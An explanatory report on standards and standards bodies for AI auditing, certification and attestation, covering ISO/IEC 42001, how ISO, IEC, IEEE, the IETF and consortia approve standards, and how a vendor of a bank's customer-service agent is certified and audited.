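# Open standards and standards bodies for AI auditing, certification and attestation

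## What AI audits, certificates and attestations claim, and who stands behind them

AI auditing, certification and attestation let people outside a company check its claims about its AI systems. The checker compares the company, or one of its products, with requirements written in advance, then signs a statement of the result. Such checks have been used for generations on electrical goods and company accounts, but they are new for AI. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies in Geneva, published ISO/IEC 42001, the first standard for how an organisation manages AI, only in December 2023. By the second half of 2026, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM held certificates for the standard.

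How much a reader can learn from such a certificate depends on what the auditor examined and who vouches for the auditor. The terms for both predate AI and have much stricter meanings than they do in everyday speech.

### The written rule

Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), which takes its definition from an ISO/IEC guide, defines a standard as a document that its drafters agreed on by consensus, that a recognised body approved, and that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics" for common and repeated use. The definition covers both requirements, worded with "shall", and guidelines, worded with "should" or "may", but a company can fail only the requirements.

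NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, notes that a standard may describe how to measure a risk without setting the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Standards bodies often prefer to leave that level out because they hesitate to settle disputes about values and because such standards go out of date more slowly. To set a level, a standard for auditing bias would have to state how far a system's performance may vary between racial groups before it counts as biased. The report warns that without such a limit, the public cannot infer from a company's compliance that it has managed the risk acceptably, and someone else, usually a legislature or a regulator, has to set the limit.

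A requirement also needs a method for testing it. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates the law that demands fairness, the standard that specifies what fairness means, the procedure for assessing it, the tools that measure it and the certificate. ISO/IEC has published one procedure for measuring the classification accuracy of machine-learning systems and another for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Agarwal and Nene found procedures missing in other areas, notably AI incident reporting, and an auditor without an agreed procedure has to improvise one.

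### What makes a standard open

Two lists of principles dominate discussion of openness. The first comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under its agreement on technical barriers to trade, member states are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards, so a WTO committee had to define which standards count as international. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, a note from the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, lists the six principles: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension", meaning that poorer countries should have a real chance to take part. The note presents the ISO and IEC rulebook as the way to safeguard these principles.

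The second list is OpenStand, which the leaders of five organisations signed in August 2012. The organisations included the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE. *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, Mills and colleagues, 2013) sets out its five principles of due process, broad consensus, transparency, balance and openness. It also states that adoption should be voluntary and that the market determines a standard's success.

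Both lists include "openness" but define it differently. The WTO's principle is that a standards body should admit the relevant bodies of all member countries without discrimination. ISO and IEC fit this well because their members are national bodies, but a researcher or campaigner who wants a say must normally go through one of those members. OpenStand's principle is that processes should be open to "all interested and informed parties".

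Even a standards process open to everyone can produce a text that some people cannot read or must pay to use. In early 2024, NTIA staff could not view the draft of an ISO/IEC standard on assessing the impact of AI systems without membership or access through a national body, although the public may comment on such drafts at a later stage. They also found that eleven ISO/IEC and IEEE documents that people had cited to the agency cost more than $1,700 in total. One was an IEEE standard priced at $196. IEEE's standards arm had signed OpenStand, but the price did not break that commitment, because OpenStand promises specifications "accessible to all" without promising them free of charge.

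Patents can add a separate cost. Housley and colleagues explain that the terms for implementing a standard can range from royalty-free to "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory", which lets the patent holder charge a fee. A company may therefore download a specification for free and still owe money to implement it. Other standards cost a few hundred dollars to read but require no further payment to implement.

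### Who checks, and what the check is called

ISO and IEC define the terms for checking in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17000. *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The object assessed may be a product, a service, a set of data, a person, an organisation or a claim, and the result may be negative.

An audit is one form of conformity assessment. The auditor gathers information about the object and evaluates it objectively against requirements that existed before the audit began. Much of what people call AI auditing is looser than this. A team that probes a model for two weeks to see what goes wrong may learn a great deal, but it isn't testing the model against a requirement. In a comment that NTIA quotes, the accounting firm PwC objected to this loose usage because, without reference to accepted standards,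 readers can't tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the findings provide.

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies checks by the checker's relationship to the object being checked. In a first-party check, the provider does the checking itself or through a consultant it hires and controls. An AI developer therefore cannot turn an internal review into an outside one by hiring such a consultant. A second-party check comes from someone with a user interest in the object, which under the standard includes purchasers, consumer groups and regulators. A third-party checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

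Independence in this vocabulary means freedom from another's control or authority, and the definition does not cover who pays. Bias and conflicts of interest fall under a separate term, impartiality. An outside contractor paid by a developer but free to reach its own conclusions can therefore count as a third party and still have a commercial reason to please the developer. Most disputes over AI certification concern this gap between independence and impartiality.

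After the evidence is collected, someone reviews it, decides whether the object meets the requirements and issues a statement. A provider's statement about itself is a declaration. A third party's statement is a certification, or an accreditation if it confirms that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. Each statement has a scope, and its issuer can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC says that the statement does not by itself offer "contractual or other legal guarantees".

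ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates. Private certification bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and an accreditation body has vetted some of them, but not necessarily all. CEPA reports that in January 2026 the UK's accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) as the first body under its scheme to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these certification bodies.

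Not every chain ends with a public authority. ISO/IEC 17000 allows an accreditation body to draw its authority from government, but also from contracts, market acceptance or a scheme owner, the organisation responsible for a certification programme. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up founded to certify and insure AI agents, accredits the auditors of its own certificate, AIUC-1. Zeltser observes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework's claim to be a standard therefore rests on AIUC's own authority. BSI works in both kinds of chain, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the start-up's certificate alongside BSI's older business. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a respected auditor's name on a document who checked the auditor for that particular job.

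### Two meanings of attestation

ISO/IEC uses "attestation" for the issuing of any such statement of conformity, while accountants use it for a signed professional opinion on someone else's claim. The best-known example in technology is the SOC 2 report, in which a certified public accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' data. The company's management first asserts in writing that it has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. The accountant then gives an opinion on both points and, in some engagements, on whether the controls worked, as the Journal of Accountancy explained in 2011. arc42's *SOC 2*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, notes that the result is a report, not a certificate, despite common usage.

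Computer engineers use "attestation" differently, for a process in which nobody forms an opinion. In remote attestation, a chip in a distant computer measures the software the computer has loaded, signs the measurement with a secret key and sends it to whoever asked. The recipient checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value expected for a known piece of software.

Attestations by accountants and by chips can fail in different ways. An accountant can weigh evidence and notice that a company doesn't follow its written policy, but can also be careless or too friendly with the client, and the opinion covers a period that has already ended. A chip has no client relationship to bias it and can produce a new attestation every minute, but it can't judge whether the software is good. Trust in its attestation depends on the chip's maker and on the key staying secret.

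### Four things to check, and the bodies involved

AI checks examine four different things. An auditor can examine how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what happens after a failure. Testers can examine a system by giving it tasks and attacking it. An accreditation body examines the auditor. Remote attestation checks the software running on a machine at a given moment. Passing one check is little evidence of passing the others, since a well-run company can ship a bad product and the software on a server may differ from the version that was tested.

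*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, reports that hundreds of private organisations write standards for information technology, but relatively few of them work on AI. These are the most relevant bodies, along with some that check or certify.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| ISO | Writes international standards through committees of national bodies |
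| IEC | Does the same for electrical and electronic technology, and shares the AI committee with ISO |
| ITU | Writes telecommunications standards as an agency of the United Nations |
| CEN and CENELEC | Write European standards, including those the European Commission requested for the EU's AI Act |
| ETSI | Writes European standards for telecommunications and related technology |
| IEEE | Engineers' association with a standards arm, active on AI ethics and transparency |
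| IETF | Writes the technical protocols of the internet |
| W3C | Writes the technical standards of the web |
| C2PA | Industry consortium with a specification for recording where images, video and sound come from |
| NIST | US agency whose AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and leads to no official certificate |
| UKAS | Accredits certification bodies and laboratories in the United Kingdom |
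| BSI | Britain's national standards body, which also sells certification |
| AICPA | US accountants' institute that sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports |
| AIUC | Start-up that owns the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents |

### A bank buys a customer-service agent

Suppose a European bank wants to buy an AI agent that answers customers' messages, looks up their accounts and issues small refunds. The vendor presents four documents.

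The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside body examined how the vendor manages AI and found that it meets the standard. It does not show whether this agent gives correct answers or resists misuse. The bank must also read the certificate's scope, because large technology companies have obtained the certificate for only parts of their AI operations.

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a vendor's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. Zeltser notes that it does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

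The AIUC-1 certificate assesses the product most directly, because testers have attacked a particular agent and auditors have reviewed the controls around it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit that lists such certificates in a public registry, describes the testing as quarterly and the review as annual. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells customer-service agents, so certificates of different dates may rest on different versions. The vendor chooses which agent to submit, so the certificate does not establish that the bank will run the agent that was tested. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

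The remote attestation token is a short signed message from the vendor's server. It shows that the server had loaded software with a particular digital fingerprint when the bank asked, but not that the software is any good. The bank can link the token to the AIUC-1 tests only if someone recorded the fingerprint of the version that the testers attacked.

All four documents describe the vendor's side of the purchase, but the bank will connect the agent to its own accounts and payment tools, write its own instructions and set its own refund limit. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, says that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a deployment configured this way is properly controlled. It recommends that the bank reassess the affected parts after a change of model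 version, prompt, tool, permission or transaction limit. AIUC earns money from assessments of this kind, but the argument holds regardless of that interest, because a test of an agent that could not issue refunds contains no evidence about how it issues them.

The bank also remains responsible, whatever paperwork it receives. A service auditor's report helps a customer assess a risk but does not relieve the customer of it, the Journal of Accountancy wrote in 2016. Similarly, banks could not rely solely on certificates and audit reports over time under the European Banking Authority's outsourcing guidelines, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Those guidelines applied to technology services until the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act took over in January 2025.

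AIUC sketches possible further evidence for the refunds. The bank restricts the agent to approved tools, caps the amounts, logs every tool call and perhaps requires a human to approve sensitive payments. An independent tester then tries to make the agent pay out money it should not, and reports which attempts succeeded, what the bank fixed and what risk remains. The bank decides whether to accept that risk.

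## How ISO, IEEE, the IETF and industry consortia write a standard

Very different groups approved the standards behind the documents in the bank's file. National delegations voted on ISO/IEC 42001, while engineers work out message formats for remote attestation on public IETF mailing lists. AIUC owns its standard outright and revises it every quarter. Each group's procedure determines who can object to a requirement before an auditor applies it, and how far the standard lags behind the technology.

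### National votes at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC wrote 42001 in JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology. The subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025, it had 49 national bodies as participating members, 26 as observers, and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). It had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way.

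A national body is one country's standards organisation, such as BSI in Britain or ANSI in the United States. ANSI also runs SC 42's secretariat. Participating members must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings, while observers receive the documents and may comment. Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as China's. The experts who write the text sit in smaller working groups. Their national bodies appoint them, but they formally act in a personal capacity, so a technology company's engineer appointed by ANSI represents neither the company nor the United States.

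ISO/IEC (2026) set out the route from idea to publication in the latest edition of their *Directives, Part 1*.

| Stage | Text | Default time for votes or comments | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members voting say yes, and at least five (in a committee of SC 42's size) supply experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | None fixed | The working group agrees on a draft |
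| Committee | Committee draft | 8 weeks | The chair judges that members have reached consensus |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | Two voting thresholds, explained below |
| Approval | Final draft | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |

SC 42's resolutions show how projects begin. In Seoul in April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) registered a "preliminary work item" on guidelines for auditing AI management systems. This lets experts explore a topic before they propose a standard, and under the 2026 rules the item lapses if no proposal follows within 24 months. In Versailles that October, SC 42 took the next step for another project, a framework for describing machine-learning models. It asked its manager to open a twelve-week ballot on the proposal, attached a draft outline and backed a Chinese nominee as project editor.

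Most of the bargaining happens at the committee stage, when national bodies send comments and the committee must respond to every one. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair and the committee manager decide whether an objection amounts to such opposition. Objectors have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the matter.

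The enquiry vote is open to every national body, including those that take no part in SC 42. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 24 national bodies return these ballots:

| | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Other national bodies | 3 | 1 | 0 |

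Abstentions do not count. Among the participating members, 12 of 17 votes (71%) favour the draft, which is enough, but 6 of all 21 votes (29%) are negative, so the draft fails. If one of the five participating members that voted no had sent no technical comments with its ballot, its vote would not count. The draft would then have 12 of 16 participating votes and 5 negatives out of 20, exactly a quarter, and it would pass. A country that opposes a draft for political or commercial reasons therefore also needs a technical objection for its vote to count.

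If only participating members vote, a draft in effect needs three-quarters in favour, because the limit on negative votes is stricter than the two-thirds test. The two-thirds test matters when many countries outside the committee vote yes, because it prevents them from approving a draft that the committee's own members oppose.

A draft that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. If it passes with technical changes, the committee usually prepares a final draft, on which national bodies vote yes or no. The committee can no longer make technical changes at that point, and it keeps any comments for the next revision. If the draft fails the enquiry vote, the committee can revise it, turn it into a lesser kind of document or cancel the project.

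### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF has no national delegations, formal membership or binding votes. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft. To advance it, the authors normally need a working group whose charter covers the subject. The group's chairs ask on its mailing list whether participants want to adopt the draft. If the group adopts it, the group takes over control of the content from the authors.

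Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) explains how chairs should recognise "rough consensus". They should ask whether the group has properly answered every technical objection, rather than count supporters. The group can consider an objection, reject it for good reasons and still have rough consensus even if the objector remains unhappy, but a large majority can't override an objection that nobody has answered. This also protects a group against a company that sends many employees to support its proposal. At meetings, participants sometimes hum for or against an option so that the chair can gauge the room, but Resnick treats the hum as a way to start a discussion rather than to decide the question.

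At ISO's enquiry stage, two or three countries with a sound objection can be outvoted. The IETF's method gives such an objection more weight, but it also gives the chairs more discretion and lets a determined participant keep an argument going for a long time.

When an IETF working group thinks a draft is ready, its chairs issue a last call for objections within the group. An area director, who oversees several groups, reviews the text, and then the whole IETF community gets a last call. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, made up of the area directors and the IETF chair, does the final review. Any member can hold up a document until the authors deal with a stated problem. An editor then publishes the approved text as an RFC, short for "Request for Comments". IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* shows one group part-way through these steps in spring 2026, with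 one draft due for area director review and another at revision 23.

A new standards-track RFC normally begins as a Proposed Standard. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (RFC 6410; Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) requires independent implementations that work with one another, and wide and successful use, before a specification can become a full Internet Standard. Much of the internet runs on Proposed Standards whose supporters never sought promotion. ISO and IEC do not require evidence of implementation or use at any stage, so their members can approve a standard for managing AI before any company has tried to follow it.

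People often mistake an Internet-Draft for a standard, partly because it has the same layout as an RFC, a formal title and a page on an IETF website. A company can truthfully announce that it has "submitted a specification to the IETF" when one employee has uploaded a file that nobody else has read. A filename beginning "draft-ietf-" normally means that a working group has adopted the text, while an individual's draft usually has an author's surname in place of "ietf". Even an adopted draft can change completely or lapse, and some RFCs are informational or experimental rather than standards. Individuals have submitted many drafts on AI agents, and a vendor may cite one as if the IETF had endorsed it.

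### Ballots at IEEE and contracts in consortia

IEEE combines open drafting with a formal ballot. Its standards board authorises a project and a working group writes the text. People with an interest in the subject join a separate balloting group in advance, and that group votes on the draft. In most projects individuals vote, but in some only companies and other organisations do. IEEE checks that no single category of interest, such as producers or users, dominates the balloting group. A voter who votes no must explain what change would resolve the objection. The working group responds, and the balloting group sees the changed text and the unresolved objections before it votes again.

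A consortium is a group of organisations, usually companies, that agree to develop specifications together. The founders set the goal, the membership fees and the patent terms in the founding contract, so they can start with people who already agree on the main points. W3C publishes its drafts for public comment and asks for evidence of working implementations, but other consortia share their drafts only with members until release.

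An ISO or IEC committee may also adopt an outside organisation's published document as a "Publicly Available Specification" after an eight-week ballot, if a simple majority of the participating members that vote are in favour. A consortium can therefore write a text privately and later obtain an ISO or IEC label for it, though not the full status of an International Standard.

| | ISO/IEC | IEEE | IETF | Consortia |
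|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National bodies | Balloting group and standards board | Chairs and steering group, by rough consensus | Members, under their contract |
| Pace | Up to 36 months to the final vote, with one extension of up to 12 | Usually years | No fixed limit, often years | Can be months if members agree |
| Cost of taking part | Staff time, travel and sometimes national fees | Staff time and often membership fees | Mailing lists are free, meetings cost money | Usually membership fees |
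| Patents | Holders state whether they will license on reasonable terms | Holders may give a similar assurance | Participants disclose patents they know of | Set by contract, royalty-free at W3C |
| Finished text | Usually sold | Usually sold, some free | Free | Usually free |

### Who turns up

Formal access to SC 42 has widened. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020) listed 31 participating members. Five years later there were 49, and national bodies from developing countries now make up more than a third of the membership. About 250 people attend SC 42's plenary meetings, half of them remotely. Remote attendance cuts travel costs, but an expert still needs an employer willing to pay for several years of drafting and meetings, an expense that a company selling AI can justify more easily than a charity can.

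Organisations without a national seat can join as liaisons. ISO's published list includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together. These three can comment, propose new projects and appoint experts, but they cannot vote. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, can contribute only within a working group. TIC Council, the trade association for testing and certification companies, has the same status, so firms that may later sell audits against a standard can help write it. These firms know which requirements an auditor can check, but they also gain from standards that call for more audits.

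A standards group that anyone can join may still have few authors. The IETF's remote attestation working group has an open mailing list, but Henk Birkholz, an engineer, was an author of 11 of the 13 working-group drafts on the group's page in spring 2026. Few people have both the expertise and the time to write drafts, and those who keep writing them gain influence.

The price of the finished text also affects who can check a certificate. ISO and IEC sell the 51-page standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), so a customer has to pay to learn what a certified vendor has agreed to do. They own the copyright in both the drafts and the published standard, which limits how freely critics can circulate them. Defenders of paid texts reply that somebody has to fund the work. National bodies' dues pay for most of the ISO and IEC offices in Geneva, and many of those bodies earn part of their income from selling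 standards. The IETF gives its texts away because meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society, a non-profit, cover its costs.

Patents are more of an obstacle for a technical format than for a management standard such as 42001, which mainly tells organisations what to do. When ISO and IEC participants identify a patent that a standard would require people to use, the patent holder must say whether it will negotiate licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Without that statement, ISO and IEC cannot publish the standard unless their governing boards authorise it. Even a reasonable fee may exclude a volunteer project that gives its software away.

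### Forty months for ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42 identified a possible need for an AI management standard in 2019 and studied the idea before starting work. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* dates the start of the pre-draft phase to 26 August 2020, the draft phase to 9 November 2022 and publication to 18 December 2023. The final vote ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of the final draft from ISO/IEC (2023).

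The project therefore took nearly 40 months, not counting the earlier study. It began a few months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that then interested mainly developers and researchers. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the draft phase began, and the standard came out just over a year later. By then, many companies were using systems that hardly existed when the experts began writing.

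More than 26 of the 40 months passed before the draft phase. Under the 2026 rules, ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that does not reach the final vote within 36 months, unless the committee gets an extension. Measured from August 2020, ISO/IEC 42001 would have missed that deadline by about six weeks.

The committee may leave the first edition of a standard unchanged for up to five years before it must decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it, although it can begin a revision earlier. SC 42's 2025 plan calls for assessing possible revisions to the foundational standards, which include 42001, in the next 36 months.

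### Attempts to write standards faster

ISO and IEC have shortened the enquiry vote from five months in 2009 to twelve weeks now, and the final vote from the eight weeks that ISO/IEC 42001 received to six. An earlier edition of the ISO/IEC rules had already let ISO committees skip the final vote after a successful enquiry. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have gone further and agreed to skip it for some delayed AI Act standards even where the text needed changes.

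The default periods for the proposal, committee, enquiry and final ballots add up to 38 weeks, about a quarter of the 36 months allowed, so shorter votes can save only a limited amount of time. The experts spend most of the remaining time drafting, negotiating and answering comments.

A committee can also publish documents with a lower status than an International Standard. A Technical Specification may contain requirements and needs a two-thirds majority in an eight-week ballot, without an enquiry vote. A Publicly Available Specification needs a simple majority, but ISO and IEC withdraw it after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another kind of document. A Technical Report also needs a simple majority, but it cannot contain requirements, so nobody can certify a company against it.

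NIST is trying to shorten the drafting stage. Its own AI guidance consists of voluntary guidelines, which NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes from standards. In March 2025 the agency announced a pilot of "zero drafts", detailed texts that it prepares with public comments and then offers to a standards body as the basis for a new project. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by project leader Dunietz, gives two reasons for the pilot. People who use AI standards want some of them as soon as possible, and they want a much wider range of experts to contribute. These aims conflict in an ordinary committee because each new participant brings more comments to resolve.

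NIST collects comments on an outline, writes a draft, revises it after further comments and submits the result. People can contribute by email without joining a national body, and NIST puts their comments on the public record. NIST chose two topics for the pilot. The first is the public documentation of AI models and datasets, including lists of facts that developers should or could disclose. The second is testing and evaluation, for which NIST has published a detailed outline.

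Results so far are modest. NIST released the first full draft, on documentation, in July 2026, about 16 months after it announced the pilot. It took comments until 16 September, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes submission to a standards body as a later step. At the end of July the testing document was still an outline. The pilot has opened the early drafting to more people, but it has not yet been shown to save time. The 16 months come on top of the formal procedure, so the public would get a standard sooner only if the standards body cut its own drafting time by more than that. NIST also expects the receiving body to change the text. The testing draft will offer a general framework without specific methods, so it won't give auditors an agreed way to test a model.

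### Is slow consensus worth the wait?

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and finds that they lag behind the technology because reaching consensus and revising texts takes time. Schiff also objects that legislators are handing decisions about fairness and transparency to "relatively opaque (and sometimes captured) technical bodies". Delay can make capture worse, because a company that can pay an expert for three years may outlast a critic who can't. Schiff proposes "living" standards that their publishers update as AI changes, and task forces for urgent problems.

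Continuously updating a standard complicates certification, because auditors need a fixed text and buyers need certificates they can compare. Moving quickly can also mean consulting fewer people, as when a consortium of five companies can agree in a month partly because nobody else has a vote.

Supporters of slow consensus point out that it gives national bodies from dozens of countries time to examine a draft, requires the committee to answer every comment and lets a dissatisfied member appeal. Governments have more reason to rely on a text with that history, and companies have more reason to choose it over its rivals. Faster procedures alone would add to the already large number of competing standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that firms are unsure which to follow.

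Laws can be slow too. CEPA notes that the EU has postponed some of its most demanding duties for high-risk AI until 2027 and 2028. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards had given the company structure while rigid laws struggled to keep pace.

Delay seems to harm some standards less than others. Much of the text of 42001 predates ChatGPT, yet OpenAI and Anthropic later obtained certificates for it. Its management duties make sense for almost any AI system.

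Test methods cannot be so general, because a test has to fit the system and the attacks it faces, so the delay is more serious for them. SC 42's 2025 plan allows up to 36 months for a standard on testing machine-learning systems that do not keep learning after release, and five years or more for one on testing systems that do.

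## How an organisation is certified under ISO/IEC 42001

The vendor of the bank's customer-service agent has to decide what its certificate should cover before it hires an auditor. Suppose the vendor employs 200 people, about 60 of them on AI, and wants a certificate for developing and running the agent. It sets up what ISO/IEC 42001 calls an AI management system and operates it long enough to have records. An outside certification body then examines the management system in two stages and, if it grants the certificate, comes back every year.

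### What the vendor has to set up

The consultancy KPMG (2025) describes an AI management system as a structured set of policies, processes and controls for designing, developing, deploying and using AI. The vendor first defines the system's scope, meaning the products, teams and sites it covers. Its top management adopts an AI policy and decides who is responsible for what.

The vendor then carries out a risk assessment. It lists what could go wrong, such as paying a refund to a fraudster or showing one customer another's balance, and estimates how likely and how serious each event would be. It compares the results with criteria it has set for acceptable risk. In a separate impact assessment, the vendor considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. For example, an agent may misunderstand customers with poor English and leave them without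 help, even if this costs the vendor nothing.

The vendor chooses measures, which the standard calls controls, to keep the risks acceptable. Annex A lists 38 controls, covering matters such as the origin of training data, event logs, incident reports and suppliers. The vendor need not adopt them all, but it must compare its choice with the list to check that it hasn't overlooked anything. It then writes a statement of applicability, which gives its reasons for including or leaving out each control. A company that only uses other firms' AI might leave out the controls on training data.

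One control requires the vendor to define how it will test the agent and what criteria it will use. The standard does not set the criteria, so two vendors can test similar agents against very different criteria and both conform.

The vendor must also audit itself at planned intervals. According to *How Can Companies Prepare For ISO 42001 Audits?*, a guide from the compliance firm Bright Defense, these internal audits typically cover the risk and impact assessments, a selection of the Annex A controls, and records showing that staff follow the written processes. Qualified employees or a hired professional can conduct them. Management reviews the results and corrects any failures, ideally before the outside auditors find them.

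### From application to certificate

Two standards govern the outside audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every body that certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. ISO (2025) sells the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006 for 159 Swiss francs, but India's accreditation board for certification bodies (NABCB) has reproduced most of both standards in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

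In its application, the vendor states the scope it wants and names any consultant who helped build its management system. It must also declare any material the auditors will not be able to see, such as source code or raw data. The certification body judges whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the vendor grants suitable access.

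In stage 1, the auditors study the system's design, mainly from documents, and judge whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. LRQA, a certification body, says in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* that this visit usually lasts two days. The auditors point out anything that might count as a failure in stage 2, and the vendor has time to deal with it beforehand.

Stage 2 tests whether the system works in practice and whether the vendor follows its own policies. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and review a sample of records. If the vendor's policy requires a security engineer to approve every new tool the agent can use, an auditor might pick five recent tools and ask to see the approval for each. A sample can miss problems, and the auditors must say so at the closing meeting and in their report.

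If two approvals are missing, the auditors record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a stated requirement. They cite the requirement and the evidence but may not suggest the cause or the remedy, because that would be consulting. The vendor has to find the cause and propose a correction. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, for example if the vendor has done no impact assessment at all. Two missing approvals would probably be a minor nonconformity.

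Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the vendor has corrected every major nonconformity. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the vendor's plan to correct it, so a vendor can hold a valid certificate while it still has known minor nonconformities to fix.

The people who decide on certification must not be the ones who carried out the audit. The certificate must state the scope, the version of the statement of applicability, and that it does not authorise the vendor to label its products, processes or services. The audit report goes to the vendor, and the certification body normally needs the vendor's consent to show it to anyone else. The bank therefore sees the certificate but not the findings, unless it persuades the vendor to share them.

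### Keeping the certificate

A certificate normally runs for three years.

| Time | Audit |
|---|---|
| Before the decision | Stages 1 and 2 |
| Within 12 months of the decision | First surveillance audit |
| Second year | Second surveillance audit |
| Third year, before the certificate expires | Recertification audit of the whole system |

A surveillance audit may cover only part of the system, but it always includes the vendor's internal audits, its handling of complaints, its corrections of earlier nonconformities and any changes since the last audit. The certification body can also audit the vendor at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint from a customer such as the bank.

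Between visits, the vendor must tell the certification body about changes that could affect its management system. The examples in 17021-1 include a new owner, new key managers and a change of scope, but not a new version of a product. The vendor could therefore replace the model behind its agent twice in a year without having to report it, provided its management system still worked as before.

If the vendor persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses a surveillance audit, the certification body must suspend the certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid. Most suspensions last no more than six months. A vendor that does not fix the problem by the deadline loses the certificate or must accept a narrower scope.

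### Audit time for a firm with 60 people in AI

ISO/IEC 42006 sets audit time mainly by the number of people whose work falls within the AI management system. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by Sensiba, a firm that carries out these audits, explains how to count them and how many audit days result. Contractors count, because duties matter more than employment status. People who split their time between AI and other work count only for the share they spend on AI.

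Suppose 40 of the vendor's engineers and product managers work full-time on the agent. Another 24 people in IT, security and legal spend half their time on it, which adds 12, and contractors add the equivalent of 8 more. The total is 60, and the rest of the vendor's staff do not count. These are three of the eight size bands that Sensiba lists, in auditor days:

| People in AI | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
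|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

An AI producer is responsible for a product from design to deployment. If the vendor has only that role, the estimate is 10 auditor days. If its staff also use other companies' AI systems within the scope, it has several roles and the estimate rises to 13. Sensiba adds that a firm with several roles can instead base its estimate on the most demanding one, which brings the figure back to 10. The estimate includes time to write the report but not to check corrections. The certification body also considers how complex the organisation is.

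Audit time per person falls steeply as companies grow. A firm of 175 people has more than seventeen times the headcount of a firm of 10, but audit time for several roles is less than three times as long. Headcount is also a poor guide to how much harm a system could do. A firm of 10 can run a product that millions of customers use, and its audit would start from five days if it were a producer.

### Who checks the auditor

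Anyone can offer to audit an AI management system. When BSI (2025) published the British edition of 42006, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, that AI developers provided many of these services, and that qualified auditors were scarce. BSI sells certification, so it gains from rules that keep out less qualified rivals. But buyers can't easily tell a careful auditor from a careless one, since both can issue a certificate to the same standard.

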